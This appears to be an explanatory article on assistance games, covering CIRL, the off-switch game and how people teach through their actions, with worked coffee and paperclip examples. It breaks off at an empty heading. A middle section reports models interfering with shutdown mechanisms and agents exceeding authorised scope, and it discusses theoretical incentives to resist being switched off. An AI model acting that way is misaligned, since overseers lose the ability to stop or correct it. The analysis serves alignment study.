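# Assistance games: how signalling, deference and cooperation arise between people and AI

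## The standard model and the assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards something the person wants, when only the person knows what that is. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the model its present form in 2016. They wanted to state precisely what it would mean for a machine to serve a person's actual wishes rather than the instructions she managed to write down. The model is interesting largely because its solutions, which describe how the two players should act, include behaviour that nobody wrote into it. The person does some things partly to inform the machine, and the machine asks questions, holds back, or lets her switch it off.

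Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, proposes the assistance game as a replacement for what he calls the standard model, the way his field has always built machines.

### The standard model

Russell starts from a definition of rational action much older than computers, under which a person acts intelligently to the extent that her actions are likely to achieve her objectives. In the 1940s and 1950s, AI researchers applied this definition to machines. A machine has no objectives of its own, so its builders have to supply one. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the resulting field as one that designs systems to optimise "a fixed, known objective". A route finder receives a destination and a number for each stretch of road, such as its length, and returns the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system, which learns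 by trial and error, receives a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to whatever happens) and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Control engineers who minimise cost functions and economists who maximise welfare follow the same pattern.

Russell grants that the standard model has worked, and increasingly well. In Go, the objective is complete because winning is all that matters. But he argues that outside artificial settings, people have very little chance of writing down what they want completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine will pursue the faulty version more effectively.

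The worry goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. If we use a machine that we cannot effectively interrupt once it has started, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning covers both of the owner's problems, that the program had the wrong purpose and that he found out too late. Russell's proposal addresses the first, in the hope that people will also be able to interrupt a machine that is unsure of its purpose.

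Russell set out the proposal as three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. What it learns about them should ultimately come from human behaviour. He intends the principles as guidance for developers, not as rules to program into the machine. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" covers commands, requests, permissions and inaction as well as ordinary choices.

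Russell concedes that uncertainty about the objective doesn't by itself take a machine out of the standard model. If the machine can never learn more about what people want, it may as well maximise the average of the possible objectives, which is itself a fixed, known objective. This averaging breaks down only when the machine can still acquire evidence about people's preferences. So the two models differ in the information that flows from person to machine while the machine is running.

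### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the definition on which later work builds. Their title was also the model's first name, which researchers still shorten to CIRL. They call the machine player the robot; "assistant" fits better, since it may be only a program. An assistance game has these parts:

- a set S of world states s, such as where the cup is and whether the fridge has milk in it;
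- a set of actions for the person, A_H, and another for the assistant, A_A;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A), which gives the probability of each next state after the two players act;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, each of which describes one thing the person might want;
- a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), the number that both players receive;
- a prior P_0(s_0, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ before anyone has moved;
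- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from the prior. Only the person observes θ. In each round, both the person and the assistant act, both receive R, and the world moves to its next state. θ can represent almost anything that determines what counts as success. For a programming task, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

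Both players know the prior, so game theorists call it common. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that this assumption lets the person calculate what the assistant will conclude from anything she does. A real person may not be able to do this with a real machine.

Published versions differ in the order of moves. In the 2016 definition, both players choose at the same moment and then see each other's choice. Lazarski and Fisac let the person go first in each round, as do Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In a one-round game, the assistant can learn from the person's choice before acting only if the person moves first. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also let θ change from round to round and let the assistant see the reward it has just earned, whereas in the original θ is fixed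 and the assistant can learn only from the history of states and actions.

### A cup of coffee

Suppose a person wants coffee, and her assistant doesn't know whether she takes it black or with milk. θ then has two possible values. Under the common prior, black has probability 0.7 and milk has probability 0.3. She moves first: she either sits down, or takes the milk jug out of the fridge and then sits down. The assistant sees which she did and pours either black coffee or coffee with milk. The payoff is 10 for the right coffee and 0 for the wrong coffee, minus 1 if she fetched the jug.

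A *policy* is a complete plan. Her policy specifies an action for each value of θ, and the assistant's specifies an action for each action it might see her take. Each player has four policies in this game, which makes sixteen pairs of policies. Ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player would make 10^20 pairs, by the formula that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give.

The *payoff* of a pair of policies is the reward that the players can expect on average before chance draws θ. Over many rounds it is the expected discounted sum

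J(π_H, π_A) = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …],

where π_H and π_A are the two policies and R_t is the shared reward in round t. The kitchen has one round, so only R_0 matters. If she fetches the jug exactly when she wants milk, and the assistant pours milk exactly when it sees the jug, the payoff is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7.

The assistant's *belief* is its probability distribution over θ, which it revises by Bayes' rule as it watches her. Under the policy just described, seeing the jug raises the probability of milk from 0.3 to 1. Suppose instead that she fetches the jug with probability 0.8 when she wants milk in her coffee, and with probability 0.1 when she wants it black, perhaps for cereal. Seeing the jug then raises the probability of milk in her coffee to 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77, and seeing no jug lowers it to about 0.09. The assistant should draw different conclusions from the same jug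 because what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. Lazarski and Fisac single out this dependence as distinctive of assistance games.

A *best response* is a policy that earns the most given the other player's policy. If she never fetches the jug, the assistant learns nothing about her taste. Black coffee is then worth 7 on average and milky coffee 3, so always pouring black is a best response. This is a simple example of Russell's concession. An assistant that can find out nothing might as well be a standard-model machine with the known objective "black 7, milk 3". Once she uses the jug to show her taste, a single average no longer works for both mornings with a jug and mornings without one.

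If the assistant always pours black, she gains nothing by fetching the jug and loses 1. Her never fetching it and the assistant always pouring black are best responses to each other. Such a pair is called an *equilibrium*, and three of the sixteen pairs are equilibria.

| She fetches the jug | The assistant pours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| only if she wants milk | milk if it sees the jug, otherwise black | 9.7 |
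| only if she wants black | black if it sees the jug, otherwise milk | 9.3 |
| never | always black | 7.0 |

In the middle row, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, even though using the milk jug to mean "no milk" seems perverse. If she wants black coffee and leaves the jug where it is, she gets milk in her cup and a payoff of 0 instead of 9.

The top row is the *optimal policy pair*, the pair with the highest expected payoff. Such a pair is always an equilibrium, because the players share a payoff and any switch that helped one of them would raise it above the maximum. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. In the bottom row, two players with identical interests can stay at 7 indefinitely because neither can do better by switching alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn that finding the optimal pair is not the same as solving the problem in practice.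 The optimal pair describes what the two could achieve if they agreed on their policies before she learned θ. Even then they get 9.7, not the 10 that an assistant with full knowledge would deliver, because informing the assistant lowers their payoff on three mornings in ten.

### Whose coffee it is

The assistant in this kitchen infers what she wants from what she does. AI researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary planning, which produces behaviour from a given reward function, by looking for a reward function that the observed behaviour would maximise. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who drinks black coffee when the fridge is empty may or may not like it that way. Some IRL methods use an extra rule to pick one candidate, while others keep a probability for each, as the assistant does.

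Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using IRL alone, where a robot watches a person, infers her reward function and then maximises it. The more obvious flaw is that a robot which takes over a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a fuller example in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises what it infers will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee, but the person would like it to make the coffee while she washes her face.

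An assistance game avoids this problem by making R depend on the person's situation, so a state in which she has her coffee scores well and a state in which the assistant is holding it does not. The assistant learns that she wants coffee but doesn't come to want coffee for itself. Its objective is always to maximise her reward, and learning only changes how well it can do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a fixed objective, so both models have one. The models differ in whether the objective is also "known", the other word in Russell's phrase.

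The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that IRL treats the behaviour it observes as expert demonstration, meaning that the person pursues their own immediate reward as if no assistant were there. People who know that a helper is watching have reason to act differently. They might show it where the spare coffee is, which delays the first cup but helps them get many more later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, using a toy example about paperclips and staples, that expert demonstration can be the wrong choice even when the machine expects it.

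### From environment to player

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model that had most of the features of an assistance game. A person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, from a finite list. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may use its turn to do nothing. All rewards count from the person's point of view, so the two share an objective. Fern and colleagues named this model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step in a world that responds partly by chance.

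The two differ in how they treat the person. Fern and colleagues take her policy as given, like the rules by which the world changes, and allow it to be arbitrarily poor. For the kitchen, they would specify how often she fetches the jug for each taste and then work out what the assistant should pour. The best solution earns 7 if she never fetches the jug and 9.7 if she fetches it whenever she wants milk. These are separate problems, and the model cannot represent her moving from one to the other because somebody is there to notice. For many purposes this is enough. One of their test cases was a tool that predicts which folder a computer user is heading for and offers shortcuts, and the assistant substantially reduced the user's effort in all three of their test settings.

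Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player who also looks for the best policy. They consider this crucial because a model without it cannot represent the person's incentive to teach. It also introduces the problem of multiple equilibria, which did not arise in the work of Fern and colleagues.

Engineers still use the older treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than twenty in the earlier work they cite. They first chose a model of how the human player behaves, then trained the assistant to approximate a best response to it. This is reasonable because engineers choose only one of the two policies, but it means that results about optimal pairs of policies don't automatically carry over to the assistants people build.

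### What the model takes for granted

Assistance games assume that the person and the assistant share a payoff. In the similar principal–agent problem, long studied by economists, an employee has desires of his own, so the employer must design incentives. The assistant in an assistance game has no such desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the gap in information, because if we could describe the correct reward function, we could program it in. This is a strong premise, since it supposes that engineers can build a machine that maximises the person's reward as far as its belief allows, and the model does not specify how. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are first of all a tool for analysis. He did not expect that designing present-day systems as solutions to such games would meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, partly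 because the available methods for tracking uncertainty about objectives were too weak.

Assistance games assume the machine's goodwill from the start, so theorems about them are no evidence that machines will be well disposed towards anyone. The theorems can show how a well-disposed but ignorant machine would behave, and how a person would behave towards it. In the kitchen, the reward includes no bonus for the assistant looking at the jug or for her being informative, which in fact carries a penalty of 1. They do these things because the right coffee is worth 10 to both of them. Likewise, the designers add no reward for obedience in the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which the assistant may act at once or wait for the person's decision. Whether the assistant waits depends on what it believes about the person and her judgement.

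## Why a machine with a fixed objective does not ask or defer

Suppose the assistant in the kitchen is certain that the person takes her coffee black. Asking her first would interrupt her and reduce its reward from 10 to 9, so it pours without asking. Her answer could not have helped anyway, because it could not change the assistant's belief. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility explains the evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there. If she says "milk", the assistant has to conclude that she misspoke or that its microphone is faulty.

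Decision theorists define the value of information as the difference between an agent's expected reward with the information and without it. If the assistant gives black coffee a probability q of at least one half, pouring black without asking yields an average reward of 10q, and knowing her taste yields 10, so the value of her answer is 10(1 − q). This is 3 at the original belief of 0.7, 0.1 when q is 0.99, and zero when q is 1. The assistant therefore has less reason to ask as it grows more confident, and a machine that takes its objective as known has q equal to 1 and gains nothing by asking.

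The same logic applies to deference, because a machine can find out whether an action is good by letting a person veto it. If the machine's fixed objective already determines the answer, the veto gives it no new information.

### When uncertainty makes no difference

Being unsure of the objective doesn't automatically change this. Russell's concession, that a machine which can learn nothing more may as well maximise an average, has a short proof. An agent with belief b(θ) that follows a plan π expects to earn

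Σ_θ b(θ) · E_π[R_0(θ) + γR_1(θ) + …].

If nothing the agent will ever see depends on θ, its actions can't depend on θ either, and the probability of each event is the same for every θ. The average over θ can then move inside the expectation, which leaves the expected sum of a single reward function, R̄ = Σ_θ b(θ)R(·; θ). The agent knows R̄ completely, and any plan that is best for the uncertain agent is also best for an agent that takes R̄ as the true reward.

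Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to their paperclip example. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. After watching her, the assistant must work alone, and it can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that, given what it saw, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. The mean is 1/2, so the assistant makes 50 of each, which has an expected value of 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of either item. If θ is really 0.6, 90 paperclips would have been worth 54, but the assistant can't know that.

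Now suppose somebody tells the assistant the true θ before it starts. By the same arithmetic, this information is worth about 3.3 on average to the assistant with the spread-out belief, and nothing to an assistant whose designers entered θ = 1/2 as a fact. The two machines behave identically as long as nobody can tell them anything.

### The person as a chance event

A machine may also learn nothing from a person who is present and able to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can happen. The machine is considering an action a, which is worth U to the person. It can carry out a immediately, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce a and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

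Suppose the assistant treats her decision as a chance event: she permits a with probability p, whatever a is worth. Waiting is then worth

p · U + (1 − p) · 0 = pU.

The assistant can get the larger of U and 0 without waiting, by acting when U is positive and switching itself off when U is negative. Waiting never does better. Suppose p, the probability that she permits the action, is 0.8. If U is 10, waiting yields an expected 8 and acting yields 10. If U is −10, waiting yields an expected −8 and switching off yields 0. The options tie only when U is 0, when she always permits a good action, or when she always stops a bad one.

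Making the assistant unsure of U doesn't help if her decision is unrelated to U. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, for an average of 4, and she permits the action at random 66% of the time. Waiting for her decision earns an average of 0.66 × 4 = 2.64, while acting at once still earns 4. The assistant would treat her refusal like a power cut caused by lightning, as something to avoid but not as evidence that it had been doing something wrong.

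A machine that knows U does not always resist, though. If it is sure that she always permits good actions and stops bad ones, it loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to bypass her or to consult her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that she must be this reliable for the machine to lose nothing by waiting whatever U is. If there is a one per cent chance that she mistakenly stops an action worth 10, waiting lowers the expected payoff by 0.1. Even then, the machine bypasses her only if it loses less than 0.1 by doing so. The basic game has no penalty for bypassing her, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a fuller model could add one for disabling the switch. If that penalty were above 0.1, the machine would leave the switch alone to avoid the penalty, not to defer to her judgement.

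### Staying switched on as a subgoal

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine would have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it with an instinct for self-preservation, contrary to what some researchers have argued. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to develop certain tendencies, including self-protection, "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a chess-playing robot. A robot that somebody turns off or destroys "plays no more games of chess", as he put it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation, so actions that allow this to happen score very badly against its objective. An objective that the robot can't pursue while switched off is enough to give it a reason to resist shutdown, even without a fear of death.

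Russell's version of the argument is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He put it more exactly in a debate with Yann LeCun and other AI researchers, which the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. In his example, an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some probability, however small, of switching it off, and the agent has a button that would switch off the person. Russell held that the agent will necessarily press the button, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

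Let the coffee be worth 1 and the probability of an interruption be ε. The agent's expected value is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − ε if it doesn't. Pressing is better for every positive ε, but only because it has no downside. If pressing delays the coffee by one step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the agent gets 0.99 by pressing, so it should press only when ε is above 0.01. Russell claimed only that one can construct such a problem, which is true. A real machine's incentive to resist would depend on how much it would lose by resisting and how likely an interruption is.

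The argument also assumes that the machine can represent its own off switch and affect whether it is switched off. A chess program that can only make chess moves has a fixed objective but never protects its plug, because no move affects whether the computer stays on. Omohundro's robot differs because it acts in the physical world and can predict the consequences. The subgoal of staying on also disappears once the machine is no longer needed to achieve the objective. A robot that has delivered the coffee gains nothing by staying on if its objective doesn't reward anything that happens later. Designers can also try to write a fixed, known objective that rewards accepting shutdown.

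### Three assistants in one kitchen

The assistant starts again with its original belief, 0.7 for black coffee and 0.3 for milk, and can ask her a question, which subtracts 1 from the payoff. We assume she answers truthfully. As in the earlier example, she fetches the jug with probability 0.8 when she wants milk and 0.1 when she wants her coffee black.

An assistant that treats the average objective, 7 for black and 3 for milk, as known pours black whatever she does. She still fetches the jug on 31 mornings in a hundred, which lowers her payoff by 1 each time, so the average payoff is 7 − 0.31 = 6.69.

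The next assistant treats her taste as unknown and her habits as given. When it sees no jug, the probability that she wants milk falls to about 0.09 and an answer would be worth about 0.9, so it pours black without asking. When it sees the jug, the probability is about 0.77 and an answer is worth about 2.3, so it asks. It does so because the expected benefit of an answer then outweighs the drawback of asking, not because anyone programmed it to ask after seeing a jug. The average payoff rises to 8.78.

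In the full game she chooses her policy too, and in the optimal pair the question disappears because the jug has already answered it.

| What the assistant takes as known | If it sees the jug | If it doesn't | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average objective | pours black | pours black | 6.69 |
| her habits, but not her taste | asks, then pours | pours black | 8.78 |
| her optimal policy, but not her taste | pours milk | pours black | 9.70 |

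The assistant in the middle row can also defer. If the action is again worth 10 or −10, and the person permits good actions nine times in ten and bad ones one time in ten, she says yes 66 times in a hundred overall, as often as the random person did. But waiting is now worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 6, compared with 4 for acting at once, because her decisions carry information about whether the action is good.

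Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce their chance event as the case in which the assistant treats the human as "an ordinary part of the environment". Fern and colleagues also model the person as part of the environment, but her actions in their model depend on her goal, so even a person with fixed habits can be informative. Deference disappears when her decision is independent of what the action is worth to her, and a modeller can avoid that without making her a second player.

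Uncertainty alone is not enough to make an agent defer, either. Neth (2025) gives two reasons: the agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but still not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

The middle assistant takes her habits as given, so it can't explain why she would fetch a jug for its benefit. In the full game, Lazarski and Fisac write her best strategy as a function of the state, her goal and the assistant's current belief. If the assistant is already sure that she takes milk, she has no reason to fetch the jug for its benefit.

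### Questions about the world

A machine with a fixed objective may still ask questions about things other than that objective. A route finder that minimises travel time requests traffic data, and a robot that knows its objective is to make black coffee might ask where the beans are. Such information can be very valuable, while information about an objective the machine already knows has zero value.

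The same reply applies to deference. Suppose a robot knows exactly how much its owner dislikes sour milk but, unlike her, can't tell whether the milk is sour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly may still lack a crucial fact that she has, and choose something she knows to be disastrous. The calculation for waiting is the same whether U is uncertain because of her tastes or because of the milk. If her veto depends on whether the milk is sour, waiting can again earn 6 instead of 4.

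So a machine with a fixed and known objective can still have reason to defer to a person about facts, but not about the objective. This matters when the machine is better informed than the person. If the robot has a sensor that detects sour milk more reliably than she does, it loses its factual reason to listen to her. A reason based on her tastes would remain, since she is the one who knows them.

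A version of the reply that is harder to answer is that her taste is itself a fact about the world. A machine could have the objective "make whatever coffee she likes" and treat what she likes as a hidden fact, like the location of the beans. The objective would then be fixed and known, and the machine would still ask about her taste. This is correct, and it describes an assistance game. Mathematically, a modeller can move θ out of the reward function and into the state.

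A standard-model machine does not ask about whatever its designers have settled in advance, and Russell's objection is that they settle too much. If they have fixed black coffee as the goal, nothing the user does will count as evidence against black coffee. If they have fixed only that the machine should satisfy her wishes, her behaviour can still count as evidence about what she wants, though not about whether the machine ought to serve her wishes. A machine whose objective can be written as a single formula may therefore still have reason to ask.

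### Cooperation for one's own payoff

Signalling and cooperation don't need an unknown objective either. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if they play repeatedly with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and the partner never cooperates again after a defection, steady cooperation is worth 30 and immediate defection is worth 14. A machine that knows its payoffs exactly and cares about nothing else should cooperate with this partner.

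Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with Machines*, tested a machine of this sort with people who did not necessarily share its preferences. Their algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), computes a set of strategies from a description of the game. It keeps those that could earn at least the average payoff per round that it currently estimates is achievable, and favours those that fit the plan its partner last proposed. It selects one, follows it for several rounds, and then updates its estimate based on what it earned. S# also uses the selected strategy to choose messages from a fixed list, which tell the partner what it will do or respond to what has just happened.

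Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma and two other repeated games through a computer that hid their partner's identity. Without messages, people seldom settled into cooperation, whether they were paired with another person or with the algorithm S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# did better than two people, mainly because many people abandoned cooperation that was working or broke their word. S# also used more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise.

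A machine can signal and cooperate without being uncertain about its objective, as S# does. Its messages concern its plans and its partner's conduct, and it uses the messages it receives to choose a strategy that raises its own payoff. Its payoffs are fixed before the first round, so S# can learn from a partner's complaint that cooperation is about to collapse, but not that it has been pursuing the wrong objective. If the partner had an off switch, S# would have a reason to respect it only so far as that improved its own score. In an assistance game, the machine can learn about the payoff itself from the person's complaint, and since both players share that payoff, neither needs threats to keep the other from exploiting them.

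### One planner for two players

A more technical objection starts from a theorem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proves that any assistance game can be rewritten as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent plans over time while part of the state is hidden from it. The hidden part is θ, and the agent maximises an expected reward that it knows how to calculate. If one agent with a known objective can reproduce the optimal policy pair, including the teaching, there may seem to be no difference between the two models.

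The single agent, however, is an imaginary coordinator rather than the assistant. It sees only what both players can see and gives each of them instructions. The coordinator doesn't know how the person takes her coffee, so it gives her a rule to apply to what only she knows, such as "fetch the jug if you want milk, otherwise sit down". It then watches what she does and tells the assistant what to pour. It earns 9.7 because it chooses both the rule she follows and how the assistant responds to her action.

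The assistant in the middle row of the table also faces a POMDP, but one that treats her habits as part of the environment. It can choose how best to interpret her fetching the jug, but not when she fetches it. A real assistant is in this position. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both actors to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", though the calculation might help in training people to be better teachers. Rewriting the game as a POMDP gives no reason to expect that a machine left alone with a fixed objective would ask, or that a person would teach it.

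### Shutdown tests on language models

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on how large language models respond to being shut down. The researchers gave each model a series of tasks and warned it that it would be shut down when it went on to the next one. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

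Benavoli and colleagues connect the result with Russell's line about coffee. A machine that rationally maximises expected utility must evade the instruction if doing so has the higher expected utility. But the experiment doesn't establish that these models maximise any fixed utility. Rewarding some outputs over others in training is not the same as giving the finished model an objective to pursue. A model might also interfere because it misjudged which instruction took priority, or because its training had favoured persistence with tasks.

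Most of the models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it appeared in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user, even though models are supposed to give the system prompt precedence. The coffee argument doesn't easily explain this difference. A machine that resisted shutdown in order to finish its task would have the same reason to do so in either case, unless the placement of the instruction changed how it interpreted the task. The finding looks at least as much like unreliable instruction-following as like a subgoal of self-preservation.

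Other tests measure what models say about shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a grader to judge how strongly a fine-tuned model resists in words when it learns that someone will turn it off or replace it. Pleading, bargaining and asking for a backup copy count as resistance, and so does a real attempt to delay the event, however polite. Expressing feelings about the event does not count. This measure can detect that fine-tuning has changed how a model talks, but it can't show whether the model would act on its words. The model may be imitating pleas in the human writing it learned from.

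In 2026 there were reports of AI agents exceeding the scope their operators had authorised. Because these reports concern actions, they are stronger evidence of a practical danger. They show that an agent can overstep a limit while pursuing a task, but not why it does so. An agent that was unsure what its operator wanted could overstep the same limit if it had a poor model of how she would react. Good behaviour doesn't reveal its cause either, since developers can train a model to ask permission whether or not it represents any uncertainty about what people want.

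The chance-event calculation suggests a sharper test. A machine that maximises a known objective loses (1 − p)U on average by waiting for a person who permits a worthwhile action with probability p. Other things equal, it should interfere more when more of the task's value is at stake or when it expects her to refuse, less when interfering would itself set back the objective, and not at all once the task is finished. An experimenter could vary each of these conditions separately. If a model's interference did not change as predicted, that would be evidence against explaining it by the pursuit of a fixed objective.

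## How people teach through their actions

In the kitchen example, the person gives up 1 unit of reward to fetch a milk jug purely so that the assistant will see it. An expert demonstrator, acting as if she were alone, would never fetch it. It isn't surprising that this signal helps, since the assistant would otherwise get no information from her. A harder test of signalling is a game in which the assistant already learns a good deal from her ordinary behaviour, and she still gains by changing it.

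### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their paperclip example as such a game. As before, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the assistant, working alone, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. But first she makes two items, in any combination, while the assistant watches. At the start, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A game with a learning phase, after which the assistant acts alone, is called an apprenticeship game.

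An expert demonstrator makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. She would be as happy with one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2. When an assistant that expects this behaviour sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average and the mixed batch of 50 each is worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips when it sees two paperclips. When it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and, as in the earlier calculation, makes 50 of each.

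Now let θ be 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly better. If she makes two staples, she earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 at once, and the assistant's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1 at once, but the assistant's mixed batch adds 50, for a total of 51, which is 4.08 more than she gets by making two staples.

When the person prefers staples more strongly, the expert choice is again the best. Making one of each yields 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is, because a paperclip and a staple are together worth 1.

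| θ | Two staples, then 90 staples | One of each, then 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.40 + 63.0 = 64.40 | 51 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 + 54.0 = 55.20 | 51 |
| 0.45 | 1.10 + 49.5 = 50.60 | 51 |
| 0.49 | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 | 51 |

Two staples earn 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ) in all. She is indifferent when

92(1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

For paperclips the condition is 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Her best response is therefore to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and otherwise to do what an expert would do.

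The assistant has no reason to change its policy in reply. Two staples now imply that θ is below 41/92, so 90 staples are an even better choice than before, and one of each still implies an average θ of 1/2. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium, and it is the optimal one.

Averaged over every θ, the improvement is modest. The expected payoff rises from 69 to about 69.27, because she deviates for only about 11 per cent of preferences. Little more could be gained, since the average would be about 69.28 even if the assistant knew θ from the start. She would still make one of each for any θ between 5/11 and 6/11 if she counted the assistant's batch at a tenth of its value, so the result does not depend on her caring greatly about that batch.

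Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove a theorem: there are apprenticeship games in which expert demonstration is not the person's best response to an assistant that expects it. If π_E is the expert policy and br(π) is the best response to a policy π, then in these games

br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E.

The theorem allows for games in which expert demonstration teaches well. Even in the paperclip game, the expert choice remains best for nearly nine preferences in ten. But the theorem shows that building an assistant to assume expert demonstration doesn't guarantee that people will demonstrate that way. At θ = 0.49, this assumption makes the assistant wrongly conclude that the person is exactly indifferent, and she benefits from the mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, and warn that wrong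 assumptions about users are a notorious source of software failures.

In an assistance game, the person teaches only as far as it changes what the assistant does for her, so she may leave it with an inaccurate belief. When θ is 0.3, she makes two staples, and the assistant ends up with a belief about θ that averages about 0.22. She has no reason to correct it, because the assistant is going to make 90 staples anyway. Research on optimal teaching, by contrast, aims for efficient learning and looks for the examples that train a learner best.

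### The 2016 simulation

Realistic problems can't be solved by comparing three options by hand, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also devised an approximate method and tested it in simulation. For the first half of the available time, a program playing the person steered a robot around a grid. The experimenters then moved the robot to a random position, where it had to act on its own. The reward at each position was a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to certain landmarks, and the robot didn't know the list of weights, θ.

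The expert demonstrator simply collected as much reward as it could. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path and φ_θ is the total that the robot would expect, on average, from someone whose weights are θ. So the first term is the reward the demonstrator earns and the second is a penalty for giving a misleading picture of θ. The number η sets the balance between them.

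In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. The robot learned where that square was and little else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map of the rewards.

The experimenters tested both demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights with 3 features and 500 with 10. Their main measure was regret, which is how much more the robot would have earned had it known θ. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and did better on two measures of how closely the inferred rewards matched the real ones. The advantage on those two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10.

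In a follow-up, they varied how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path. Many different θ have the same best path, so the demonstrator can't show a robot that expects perfection which of them is correct. If the robot allows for some mistakes, it can treat a small detour as more likely under one θ than under another.

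These results are a decade old, and both the teacher and the pupil were simulated. The teacher also knew which inference method the pupil used. The results show that teaching helps if someone can do it, but psychologists would have to study whether people do.

### Doing and showing

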